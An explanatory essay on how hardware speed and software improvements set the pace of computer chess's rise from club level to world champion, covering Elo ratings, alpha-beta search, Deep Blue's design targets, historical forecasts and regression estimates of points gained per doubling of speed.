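# How hardware growth translates into the years computers took to climb from club chess to world champion

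## Chess ratings, search speed and the formula for years

Claude Shannon and Alan Turing drew up the first designs for computer chess around 1950. Turing had no computer able to run his, so he carried out its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour per move. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Both computers and programs had improved enormously in between, and people who study the climb disagree about which improvement mattered more. Some people credit the hardware. They argue that computers became faster at a roughly steady exponential rate and that each doubling of speed added a roughly constant amount of playing strength, so these two rates determine how long the climb took. Others give software at least equal credit. The same short calculation can express either view. It needs a scale of playing strength and a link between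 strength and speed.

### The rating scale

Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, devised the scale. The American federation adopted his system in 1960 and FIDE, the international chess federation, followed in 1970. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) describes it as a numerical system that converts rating differences into scoring probabilities, and scoring percentages back into rating differences. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the ratings predict.

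Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out the rule that the American federation now uses. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so the expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64. A lead of 200 points makes the exponent −0.5 and the expected score 0.76. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1 and the expected score 1/1.1, or 0.91. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50.

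| Rating lead | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The last column comes from FIDE's rating regulations (2023), which use a printed conversion table instead of the formula. The table follows the bell curve on which Elo first based the system, so it differs slightly from the formula at 400 points. This difference has no practical effect here.

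An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.76 might win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or win 52, draw 48 and lose none. Draws are common between strong players, so their results are often closer to the second pattern.

The number 400 is a historical accident. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace it to Kenneth Harkness, whose rougher system of 1950 had already sorted American players into classes 200 points wide. Elo wanted a lead of one class to mean a score of about 75%, and dividing the rating difference by 400, twice the class width, gives 76%. As *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* points out, a lead of 400 points then corresponds to odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

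A player's rating changes when their results differ from what was expected. Under FIDE's rules, an established adult player rated below 2400 gains or loses 20 points times the difference between their actual and expected scores. A player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against an opponent rated 1700, so a win, which scores 1, adds about 15 points. A program can earn a rating in the same way by playing rated human players.

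Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Elo compared his scale with the Celsius scale, on which the size of a degree and the position of zero are both conventions. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating would change no predictions, so it is meaningless to call a player rated 2000 twice as good as a player rated 1000. The calculation of years begins by subtracting one rating from another.

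Beginners are rated at about 800, although this figure is rough because most beginners never play a rated game. The American chess federation initially assumes a rating of 750 for a newcomer of unknown age who does not appear to be an adult, and 1300 for an adult. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012), a study of how computers changed the chess world, puts an average club player at about 1500 and a player of national level at 2000 or more. Masters begin at about 2200, and an American player earns the original Life Master title by keeping a rating above that level for 300 games. Grandmasters are mostly above 2500.

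The usual round number for the world champion's rating is 2850, which describes a champion at their peak. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, in 1999 and 2000. Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882, but ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists him at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010, though still the highest in the world.

The gap between 1500 and 2850 is 1,350 points. Under the formula, that lead gives odds of about 2,400 to one, so the club player could expect roughly one draw in 1,200 games and no wins. Nobody measures such a gap directly, and FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1.00 once the lead passes 735 points. Ratings this far apart can still be compared because players at 1500 play those at 1700, who play those at 1900, and so on up.

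### How a program searches

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes two main parts of a classical chess program. A search function works through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function assigns a number to the position at the end of each sequence. Programmers measure the length of these sequences in plies. One ply is one move by one side, so a move by White and Black's reply make two plies.

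The evaluation function is usually a weighted sum. It counts the pieces on each side, with a queen worth perhaps 900 units, and adds smaller terms for the number of available moves, king safety and control of the centre. Programmers keep it simple so that it runs fast, but this makes it crude. For example, it can give a good score to a side that is about to lose its queen, because the queen is still on the board. Deeper search improves play basically because it corrects such mistakes. In this case, searching one ply deeper would include the capture, so the piece count would reflect the loss of the queen.

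To choose a move, the program carries the numbers back from the ends of the sequences to the current position. At each step it keeps the highest number among the available moves if it would be the program's turn, and the lowest if it would be the opponent's, because it assumes the opponent will find the strongest reply. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

The number of positions grows very quickly with search depth. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so two plies lead to 35 × 35, or 1,225, positions. Four plies lead to about 1.5 million and six plies to about 1.8 billion. In general, a search d plies deep with w moves at each turn ends in w^d positions.

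Most of those positions are irrelevant, and a method called alpha-beta pruning skips many of them without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that its first candidate move is worth 3 against the best reply. It then considers a second candidate, and the first reply it tries leads to a position worth only 2. The opponent can hold the second candidate to 2 or less, so the first is better, and the program can drop the second without examining the remaining replies.

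Plaat shows that, at best, alpha-beta reduces the number of end positions from w^d to about the square root of w^d. A search that would have ended in a million positions then ends in about a thousand, or the program can search twice as deep for the same work. The best case depends on trying good moves first. If the program in the example had started with the weaker move, it would have had to examine every reply to both moves. Programs therefore search one ply deep, then two, then three, and use the results of each search to order the moves for the next. The repetition adds little work, because the last and deepest search is much larger than all the earlier ones together. In strong programs, the first move tried is also the best one in more than 90% of positions, so they come close to the best case.

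The effective branching factor is how many times more positions a program must examine to search one ply deeper. It is 35 for plain minimax and the square root of 35, or about 5.9, for ideal alpha-beta. In 1991 the computer-chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated from practical experience that a program must be six times faster to search one ply deeper, which nearly matches the ideal alpha-beta figure. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey of how fast algorithms improve, uses their estimate. The match is a little lucky, because real programs do extra work by following captures and checks beyond the nominal depth, but save work by discarding some unpromising moves without a full search.

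### From points per ply to points per doubling

Let N be the number of positions a program can examine before it must move, b the effective branching factor and D the search depth in plies. Then N is roughly b^D, so D is roughly the logarithm of N to the base b. Each doubling of N adds 1/log2(b) plies at any depth. With b equal to 6, log2(b) is 2.585, so a doubling adds about 0.39 of a ply.

Tournament play allows about three minutes a move. In that time, a program that examines 100,000 positions a second gets through 18 million, which with a branching factor of 6 corresponds to a depth of about 9.3 plies. On a computer twice as fast, it examines 36 million and reaches about 9.7 plies. Six minutes on the slower computer would have the same effect, so experimenters can study the effect of faster hardware by giving a program more time. A gain of a fraction of a ply is possible in practice because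 the program deepens its search one ply at a time and can stop whenever the clock requires, so extra speed lets it complete the next ply in some positions and part of it in others.

How many rating points a ply is worth is a separate matter, and the mathematics of search trees cannot settle it. It takes an experiment. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, the computer scientist behind a chess machine called Belle, set versions of Belle that searched to different depths against each other. Between ratings of about 1400 and 2000, Grace reports, each additional ply was worth around 200 points. The conversion follows:

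gain per doubling = points per ply / log2(effective branching factor) = 200 / 2.585 ≈ 77 points

By the rating formula, a program with a 77-point lead has an expected score of about 0.61. So if two copies of the same program play a long match and one runs twice as fast, the faster copy should have a modest edge, taking about 61 of every 100 points.

The branching factor in this conversion depends on software. Without alpha-beta it would be 35, and an extra ply would take more than five doublings of speed. If a ply were still worth 200 points, each doubling would then add only 39. Alpha-beta thus makes a program stronger on any given computer and also roughly doubles what it gains from each doubling of speed, so hardware and software are harder to separate than the two rival accounts of the climb suggest.

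### The formula for years

If search speed doubles at regular intervals, and every doubling adds the same number of points, then the rating rises in a straight line. Prost gives the reason in words: computing power grows exponentially, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, and the one growth offsets the other. Depth, and with it the rating, goes up by equal steps in equal times. The time needed to cross a given stretch of the scale is then

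years = (rating range / gain per doubling) × doubling time

The first part of the expression divides points by points per doubling, which gives the number of doublings. Multiplying that by the years per doubling gives the number of years.

This version leaves out any improvement in the programs. To include it, count points per year. Faster hardware adds the gain per doubling divided by the doubling time. Better software adds some further number of points each year, and the two together set the pace:

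years = rating range / (gain per doubling / doubling time + software points per year)

When the software term is zero, this formula reduces to the first one. If software adds as many rating points a year as hardware does, the climb takes half as long.

The second formula depends on two conditions. First, the gain per doubling must be that of a fixed program on faster hardware. A figure from the historical record, in which programs and computers improved together, already includes some of software's contribution, so adding a software term would count that part twice. Second, the contributions of hardware and software must be additive. This is only approximately true because, as the alpha-beta example shows, a better search method can also change the gain from hardware.

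The rating points that software adds each year are also difficult to observe. Grace estimates them by subtracting the part that hardware explains from the total improvement in ratings. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore causes an equal and opposite error in the software estimate.

### A baseline of forty years

This worked example runs from the club player's 1500 to the champion's 2850, a range of 1,350 points. The rating gain per doubling of computing power and the doubling time come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which fitted trend lines to the records of chess programs since 1957. (This is Neil Thompson, an economist of computing, not the Ken Thompson of Belle.) The paper found a gain of 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so each doubling adds about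 73 points, close to the 77 that the search tree and the Belle matches suggest. The paper also found that the computing power chess programs used grew by 38% a year, which means it doubled in about 2.15 years. The example sets the software term to zero.

At 73 points per doubling of search speed, a climb of 1,350 rating points takes about 18.5 doublings. Equivalently, at 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, it takes 5.58 tenfold increases, which multiply speed by about 380,000. If each doubling takes 2.15 years, the climb takes about 40 years, at about 34 points a year.

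| Rating reached | Doublings since 1500 | Speed relative to the start | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 (club player) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2000 (national level) | 6.9 | 120 | 15 |
| 2200 (master) | 9.6 | 780 | 21 |
| 2500 (grandmaster) | 13.7 | 14,000 | 30 |
| 2850 (world champion) | 18.5 | 380,000 | 40 |

The years in the table rise in proportion to the rating gain, while the required speed grows exponentially. Going from club player to master requires a computer 780 times as fast and takes about half the total time. The 650 points from master to champion take about as long and require a further speedup of nearly 500 times, for a total of about 380,000. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A machine 380,000 times slower would examine about 530, and on the baseline's assumptions the same program would play about 1,350 points worse on it.

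The forty-year figure depends on three inputs, each open to dispute. The gain per doubling may not be the same at every level; in Ken Thompson's experiments, the value of an extra ply fell once Belle's rating passed about 2000. The doubling time depends on which machines are counted, because builders of chess computers not only waited for faster chips but also used more processors at once and designed special ones. The rating range depends on whether it starts with a beginner or a club player, and on which champion it ends with. In the first formula, raising either the range or the doubling time by a tenth lengthens the climb by a tenth, while a larger gain per doubling shortens it.

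Software's share is the least certain quantity. The baseline includes no separate points for software. But the programs Thompson and colleagues studied became better as well as faster, so their figure of 73 may include some of the software improvement. Grace, working by subtraction, found the estimates for chess very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of all progress.

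## The case that faster hardware set the pace

The forty-year baseline assumes no progress from software, and many of the people who built the strongest chess machines planned on something close to that. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) divides chess programmers into two camps. The emulation camp, which had more influence in the early years, wanted programs to choose moves as people do, perhaps by explicit reasoning. The engineering camp would accept any method that won games. It took over in the 1970s, when programmers noticed that a program's rating rose almost in a straight line with its search depth, by about 200 points a ply. After that, they rushed to get time on the fastest computers they could find.

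Chess 4.5, written at Northwestern University, gave unusually clean evidence because the same software ran on two machines of different speeds. In 1976 it played like a strong amateur on a Cyber 176 supercomputer. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, note that it was more than one full class weaker on its regular machine, which was ten times slower. A class is 200 points wide, so the tenfold speedup was worth more than 200 points, or more than 60 per doubling. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, who were building Deep Blue at IBM when they wrote this, thought it was clear by the late 1970s that faster hardware was the most effective way to strengthen a program that searched by brute force, examining every legal move instead of a chosen few.

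Levy and Newborn applied the argument to the history of computer chess. As Grace reports their reasoning, between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 rating points for every extra ply that faster hardware let them search. Belle had gained about the same per ply in experiments where it played copies of itself, so faster hardware seemed to explain all of the historical improvement, with no contribution from better software.

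Grace finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that software made roughly no progress in eleven years. She also points out that most of the period's best programs were rated above 2000, where Belle's gains had already begun to shrink, so the Belle matches predict less than 200 points a ply there. If hardware added less than that at those ratings, software could have made up the difference and produced the same total that Levy and Newborn described. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane offer some support for this reading. Deep Thought and Hitech, two machines built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, both played well above the level that Belle's results predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues list more selective searching and different kinds of chess knowledge among the possible reasons.

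### The speed Deep Blue needed

Deep Blue was the most expensive attempt to improve computer chess through faster hardware. It descended from Deep Thought, which Hsu and other graduate students had built. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine of Belle's class became a thousand times faster. A chart in Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* plots rating against search depth for Belle at four to eight plies, then for Hitech, Deep Thought and a Deep Blue prototype. It also marks Kasparov's rating and a target zone for the finished machine.

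Hsu and colleagues based their speed target on Deep Thought's defeat by Kasparov, who easily won a two-game exhibition in October 1989. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than the machine's. The team added another 200 points because he had studied all of Deep Thought's games and could aim for its weaknesses. At a gain of 200 points per extra ply of search, closing the 550-point gap would take 2.75 plies, which the team rounded up to 3. Each ply needs about six times the speed, so three plies need 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, times the speed. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, and 216 times that is 151 million. The team therefore put the requirement at no less than 150 million positions a second, provided the gain per ply held up.

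The answer depends a good deal on which version of the rule one uses. C. J. Tan, also of the Deep Blue team, wrote in 1995 that each tenfold increase in speed brought 200 points, or 60 points per doubling (quoted by Thompson and colleagues). A gain of 200 points for each sixfold increase is equivalent to 77 per doubling. Under Tan's version, a machine would have needed 562 times Deep Thought's speed, or nearly 400 million positions a second. Newborn had earlier suggested 100 points per doubling, and Ken Thompson remembered the same number decades later. At that rate, 32 million positions a second would have been enough. The starting speed is uncertain too. The Deep Thought that lost to Kasparov was an experimental six-processor version capable of more than two million positions a second, but the machine had earned its rating at lower speeds.

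The version of Deep Blue that beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997 averaged about 200 million positions a second, a little over the planned minimum. It was 286 times as fast as Deep Thought, or 8.2 doublings, which at 77 rating points each should have added about 630 points. Subtracting the 550-point gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov gives a predicted lead of about 80. By the rating formula, the match score corresponds to a lead of 58, so on its face the rule did remarkably well.

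The agreement is weaker than it looks. Six games measure a difference in strength with an error of more than 100 points either way, and the 200 points allowed for Kasparov's preparation are a bigger problem. That allowance was a guess, and nobody knows whether Kasparov had the same advantage in 1997 as in 1989. With it, the machines gained about 75 points per doubling, almost exactly as planned. Without it, they went from 350 points behind to 58 ahead, a gain of about 410 points in 8.2 doublings, or 50 per doubling. The results of an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, point toward the lower figure. It searched 3 to 5 million positions a second and was about 200 points weaker than Kasparov by 1995. Roughly two and a half doublings, helped by new software and more chess knowledge, had therefore closed about 150 points of the original 350, where the rule predicts more than 190 from speed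 alone.

After an earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. When the team redesigned the chip for the rematch, they put chess knowledge first and speed second. More work on the software could have made the whole system two to four times faster, which by the team's own rule was worth between 77 and 155 points. They spent the time on chess knowledge instead, presumably because they expected more from it. In his slides, Hsu calls search speed "a necessary condition" and then asks whether it is enough. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to the single-chip search engine and the massively parallel system, but also to a complex evaluation function and to search extensions, which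 follow forcing lines deeper than the rest.

All of this is consistent with a moderate form of the hardware view. Deep Thought had played well below Kasparov's level, and the plan to overtake him depended on searching a few hundred times faster. But the machine that won in 1997 had more chess knowledge as well as more speed, so its win cannot show what speed alone would have achieved.

### Forecasts of a computer champion

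A rule that links speed to strength can also predict when a machine will reach a given strength, if one knows when the speed will arrive. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues published the best documented forecast of this kind in *Scientific American* in October 1990. Deep Thought then had an American rating of 2552, had performed above 2600 in its more recent games, and examined 750,000 positions a second. Its successor, which the team expected to play its first game in 1992, would examine more than a billion positions a second, enough to search 14 or 15 plies deep in most positions. The team wrote that if the observed relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would play at a level of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record.

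If each extra ply takes six times the computation, a thousandfold speedup adds about 3.9 plies. At 200 rating points a ply, that is about 770 points, which the article rounds to 800. The article predicted less than this gain implies, saying that speed alone would allow the machine to mount a serious challenge to the champion, and that with a long list of other improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

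On Usenet that month, Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated an objection by the French chess commentator Pierre Nolot. Nolot argued that a player rated 3400 would crush Kasparov, then rated about 2800, by something like 24 points to 1 in a 25-game match, and asked why the Deep Thought team spoke only of a challenge. His figure is right, since a 600-point lead gives an expected score of 0.97. Hsu replied in the same thread that the 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. Kasparov conceded that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, but thought that he and Anatoly Karpov, his predecessor as champion, could prepare for its special weaknesses. The 1996 match went much as he had described.

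The forecast of 1992 was five years too early, mainly because the team did not reach the planned speed in time. The design called for about a thousand chips working together, each more than three times as fast as Deep Thought, and the chip alone took over three years to develop. Even in 1997, the sustained speed was only a fifth of the billion positions per second planned for 1992, although the theoretical peak did reach about a billion. No machine therefore tested the predicted rating of 3400 at the speed the team had specified. The gains in speed also came from more than the steady improvement of chips. At the average pace of one doubling every 2.15 years, the 216-fold increase that the team wanted would have taken until 2006. The team achieved it nine years sooner by designing special chips and running 480 of them in parallel.

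Ken Thompson forecast the search depth a world-class machine would need rather than the date it would arrive. In a 2005 oral history interview, he recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. He thought it would compete for the title but might not win. Belle was then searching 8 plies, and he guessed that it played at about 2300. Reaching 2800 in four or five more plies would require 100 to 125 points per ply, so the calculation allowed for much smaller gains than the 200 points per ply that Belle had shown at lower depths. In 1997, Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12 plies, and it followed forcing lines much further. Thompson's forecast has held up better than most in computer chess, though it did not cover how much chess knowledge a 12-ply machine would need.

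Other forecasts from the time came without a stated calculation. Compute! (1990), a home-computer magazine, reported in February 1990 that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years, which was about three years too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted a computer champion before 1967 without relying on any measured relation between speed and strength, and he was wrong by thirty years. Sceptics who relied on their feel for the game also made mistakes. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov answered "No way", but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament ten months later. David Levy's forecast covered a shorter period and proved correct. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) recounts that he bet $1,000 in 1968 that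 no computer would beat him by 1978, and won by defeating Chess 4.7 that year.

The forecasts that used measured gains from speed were closer than Simon's, but they were also much easier to make, because the best machine in 1990 was a few hundred rating points below the champion, while programs in 1957 could barely play a complete game. A fair test of the hardware view therefore has to cover the whole climb.

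### The record from 1957 to 2019

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a simple version of that test in *Robot* (1998), where he traces computer chess from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. He credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, "and especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. If that increase accounts for all 1,900 points, each of its seven tenfold steps added about 270 points, or 82 per doubling. This is close to the rule that the Deep Blue team used, but it is based on only two endpoints and attributes none of the gain to the good ideas.

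Thompson and colleagues made the fullest attempt to measure the relation across the entire history of computer chess. They collected records of chess programs from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, to Komodo 13.1, which played in the World Computer Chess Championship in 2019. They used games between computers and people up to 2006 and championship games between programs after that, because the best programs had become too strong for human opponents. For each program, they looked for its rating and the number of positions it examined per second.

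Thompson and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the data. Search speed grew by 38% a year, or tenfold in about seven years, and each tenfold increase came with a gain of 242 rating points. The baseline already uses both of these results. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. The 242-point estimate comes from 31 programs with usable data on both rating and speed, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 16 points. Variation in speed accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings (the R-squared). Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms that did not depend on more computing power.

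These figures make a strong case for hardware. To find how many points a year the growth in speed accounts for, multiply the gain per tenfold by the number of tenfolds per year:

242 × log10(1.38) = 242 × 0.14 ≈ 34 points a year

That leaves fewer than 4 of the 37.6 points a year for software. Adding those points shortens the baseline's climb only from 40 years to 36.

Single machines can fall far enough from the line for the difference to matter. The line starts at 1,078 points for a program that examines one position a second and reaches almost 3,090 at Deep Blue's speed of 200 million. Deep Blue's result against an opponent rated about 2800 amounts to a performance of roughly 2860, some 230 points below the line. That gap is ordinary, since programs typically lie about 180 points from the line, but 180 points corresponds to more than five years in the baseline.

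Thompson and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the growth in computing power used for chess. Their description of the chess records gives a factor of 10^8, or one hundred million, but a later passage comparing five fields gives a 140-fold increase. The first figure is the more reliable one, since it roughly agrees with growth of 38% a year, which over 62 years would multiply computing power nearly 500 million times. The second cannot describe the same data. A 140-fold increase over 62 years means one doubling every 8.7 years, and at 242 points per tenfold increase it would have added only about 520 points, whereas ratings rose by more than 2,000. The later passage may refer to a different period or measure, or it may be a mistake, but the regressions do not use its figure.

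### Why the slope may include software

The main doubt about the baseline also applies here. Programs improved over the same years as computers, so the slope may include gains from software. As a hypothetical example, if a tenfold speedup added only 121 points, half the published figure, hardware would have supplied about 17 points a year and software the other 20 or so. If both also advanced at perfectly steady rates, a line fitted to ratings and speeds would still rise 37.6 points for every 0.14 of a tenfold, which is 269 points per tenfold, with an R-squared of 100%. The result would be the same if the real hardware gain were 50 points or 250. When speed and software advance steadily together, the fitted slope measures their combined effect, and a high R-squared shows only that both were steady. The figure of 34 points out of 37.6 is therefore no evidence that software contributed little,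 because most of that agreement comes from fitting one rising trend to another.

A researcher could try to separate the effects of hardware and software by adding the calendar year as a second explanatory variable. Thompson and colleagues did something similar in their study of oil drilling, where they removed the time trend because wells become harder to find as companies exhaust the easier areas. But their main chess regression has speed as its only explanatory variable. Their conclusion is also milder than a pure hardware view. They credit computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. On that reading, some software progress is due to hardware, because nobody would have written a program to coordinate 480 chess chips without the chips.

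The paper acknowledges that two rising trends do not prove cause. Its main defence is that engineers in all five fields it studied have run experiments in which more computing gave better results. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. The paper also argues that owners of these systems spent more and more on them even while the price of computing fell, which they would hardly have done unless they were convinced that the extra power helped. It notes a possible exception for chess after 1997, when spending fell and builders may have paid less attention to whether extra computing was worth its cost.

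Experiments show that a faster machine makes a given program stronger, which nobody in computer chess doubts. They do not settle how much stronger, and the length of the climb depends on that amount. Spending is an even rougher guide, because paying for more speed shows only that the gain was worth the price to the buyer. Deep Blue's builders also chose to add chess knowledge rather than take an available speedup before the 1997 match, so their behaviour supports both sides.

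Estimating how much hardware contributed requires running one program at different speeds. Chess 4.5 on its two computers is a small example, and the Belle matches are a larger one. If a tenfold speedup was worth 200 points, as Tan's rule states and Chess 4.5 suggests, then speed growing at 38% a year supplied 28 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or about three-quarters. This estimate of hardware's share is more defensible than nine-tenths because it does not depend on the two trends. But it assumes that a gain observed at one level of play holds over the whole range.

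### Removing the common trend

Thompson and colleagues also tried a statistical remedy called first differences, which compares the change in speed from one program to the next with the change in rating. For example, it tests whether a program three times as fast as the one before it in the record is also rated higher, and by how much. Any steady improvement in software adds a constant gain from each program to the next, which the calculation separates from the effect of speed. If speed still matters after this, the explanation cannot be that two trends merely happened to rise together.

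For chess, the effect shrinks to 93 points per tenfold increase in speed, or 28 per doubling, with a standard error of 55. R-squared falls from 0.88 to 0.03, so differences in speed explain almost none of the differences in rating between one program and the next. If the 93-point estimate were right, a climb of 1,350 points would need 14.5 tenfold increases, which would take a little over a century at seven years each. Computers made the climb in far less time, so software rather than hardware would have to account for most of the gain.

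There are good reasons not to take the test literally. The paper calls it demanding because it requires new hardware to raise ratings at once, while programmers may need years to learn to exploit a faster machine. The test therefore misses gains that arrive a few programs later.

Errors in the recorded speeds are a further reason. Over the whole record, speed grew by about eight powers of ten, so it hardly matters if some entries are wrong by a factor of two or three. Between one program and the next, the real change in speed may be no bigger than the error. The comparison then mixes real speedups with imaginary ones, and since imaginary speedups add no rating points, the average gain looks too small. If V is the variance of the true changes in speed, on the scale of powers of ten, and E is the variance of the error in each recorded speed, then

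estimated gain = true gain × V / (V + 2E)

The error counts twice because each change is calculated from two recorded speeds. To turn a true gain of 242 into an estimate of 93, the typical error in a recorded speed would have to be about nine-tenths as large as the typical true change. That is a large error, but perhaps not an impossible one. Deep Blue's sustained speed was 200 million positions a second and its peak was about a billion, so a record that mixes sustained and peak figures can contain errors of up to a factor of five.

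Errors in the ratings make the estimate less certain but do not pull it toward zero. Differences in software between neighbouring programs also make it less certain, and they can bias it as well. After 1997 builders turned from special machines to cheaper computers, and the programs on them remained very strong. When a slower machine with a better program follows a faster one in the record, the comparison makes speed look less useful than it was.

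The chess result also has faults that suggest an error in the data. The main regression used 31 programs, so there should be 30 differences between neighbours, but the check reports 82. In the study's parallel analysis of Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess, the number falls from 104 to 103, as it should. The unexplained part of the chess differences is typically 1,767 points from one program to the next, which is more than the gap between a club player and the world champion. Successive programs could hardly have differed by so much regularly, but a few missing ratings entered as zeros would produce such a figure. The paper offers no explanation. For Go, where the numbers are consistent, the same check lowers the gain per tenfold increase only from 246 to 209.

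The chess estimate has a standard error of 55, so it is compatible with anything from zero to about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. If the chess data are reliable, this rules out the main regression's 242, but not Tan's 200. If speed doubles every 2.15 years and software makes no separate contribution, the different figures give the following times for the climb from 1500 to 2850.

| Basis for the gain | Points per tenfold | Points per doubling | Years |
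|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's suggestion | 332 | 100 | 29 |
| Moravec's endpoints | 271 | 82 | 36 |
| 200 points per sixfold (Hsu and colleagues) | 257 | 77 | 37 |
| Thompson and colleagues, main regression | 242 | 73 | 40 |
| Tan's rule | 200 | 60 | 48 |
| Thompson and colleagues, first differences | 93 | 28 | 104 |

The builders' figures thus range from 29 to 48 years, even though everyone agrees that faster hardware drove the progress. Moravec's number and the main regression fall within that range, but both come from the historical record and so include any gains from software. Tan's rule is the most likely to describe the effect of speed alone, because Chess 4.5 gained at least that much from a faster computer with no change to the program.

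## The case that better software did as much

Running Chess 4.5 on two computers showed how much extra speed strengthens a single program. The reverse experiment runs different programs on the same computer, so any difference in strength must come from software. This removes the main doubt about the regression on historical records. Most of the evidence that software did at least as much as hardware comes from such comparisons.

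### Old and new programs on equal hardware

Grace uses one such comparison against Levy and Newborn, who attributed the gains of the 1980s entirely to hardware. It comes from CCRL, a rating list that adjusts thinking times to give every program the equivalent of the same machine. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2,892 on that list, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. The difference of 210 points (Grace's text gives 204) gives the newer version an expected score of 77% against the older one. By 2013 another program, Komodo, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1 with the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, as much as the trend line since 1957 gives for hardware and software together.

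Grace warns against extending this rate to earlier decades, when progress was steadier, because nearly all the progress after 2006 came in one jump. She argues only that if software contributed so much after 2006, it would be surprising for it to have contributed almost nothing before.

The jump on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list came in 2008, when new hardware and new software each raised ratings sharply. The association replaced its 1,200 MHz test computers with four-core machines running at 2.4 GHz, and at the same time Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. Grace separates the two effects by looking at CCRL and a third list, CEGT, where the top rating also rose sharply although neither had changed its hardware. That part of the rise must have come from Rybka. The jump on the Swedish list was larger by roughly 120 points, which is also what the average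 program on that list gained when the computers changed.

She then divides up the 120 points. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. From CCRL's results she puts each doubling of cores at 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system at about 30, which leaves between zero and 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. This is much less than the 60 to 77 points per doubling that the builders of Deep Blue used, and less than the 60 that chess programmers usually quoted on internet forums. The estimate is fragile because a program that could use only one core gained nothing from the other three, so as much as 90 points of its gain would have come from the faster processor.

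The claim that hardware and software contributed equally must also fit the total rate of progress. If ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and hardware supplied half, it added about 19 points a year. With speed doubling every 2.15 years, that is 40 points per doubling, well below the 60 that Chess 4.5 suggests. Grace's own estimate of the total is about fifty points a year, and half of that gives 54 points per doubling, which is much more plausible. At her rate, the climb from 1500 to 2850 takes 27 years, or 54 with hardware alone.

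### How much speed an old program needs to catch up

Comparing programs over a longer period is difficult because the old program loses every game. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes an overnight match on one modern computer between Stockfish, the leading free chess program, and Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Under the rating formula, a player 1,100 points weaker should still draw three or four games in 1,000, so the gap was probably at least that large. Nobody has checked the formula for matches this uneven, and Rebel had to run through an adaptor, but the result is still striking. On a Pentium computer of its own time, Rebel was rated 2415, well inside the human range.

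Hippke needed two programs closer in strength for a measurement, so he chose Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He gave the older version more time until the two were level. It needed about 32 times as much, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. He also estimated that a good home computer processor for under $1,000 ran Stockfish at 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, or about eight times as fast. That speedup closed 189 points of the gap between the versions.

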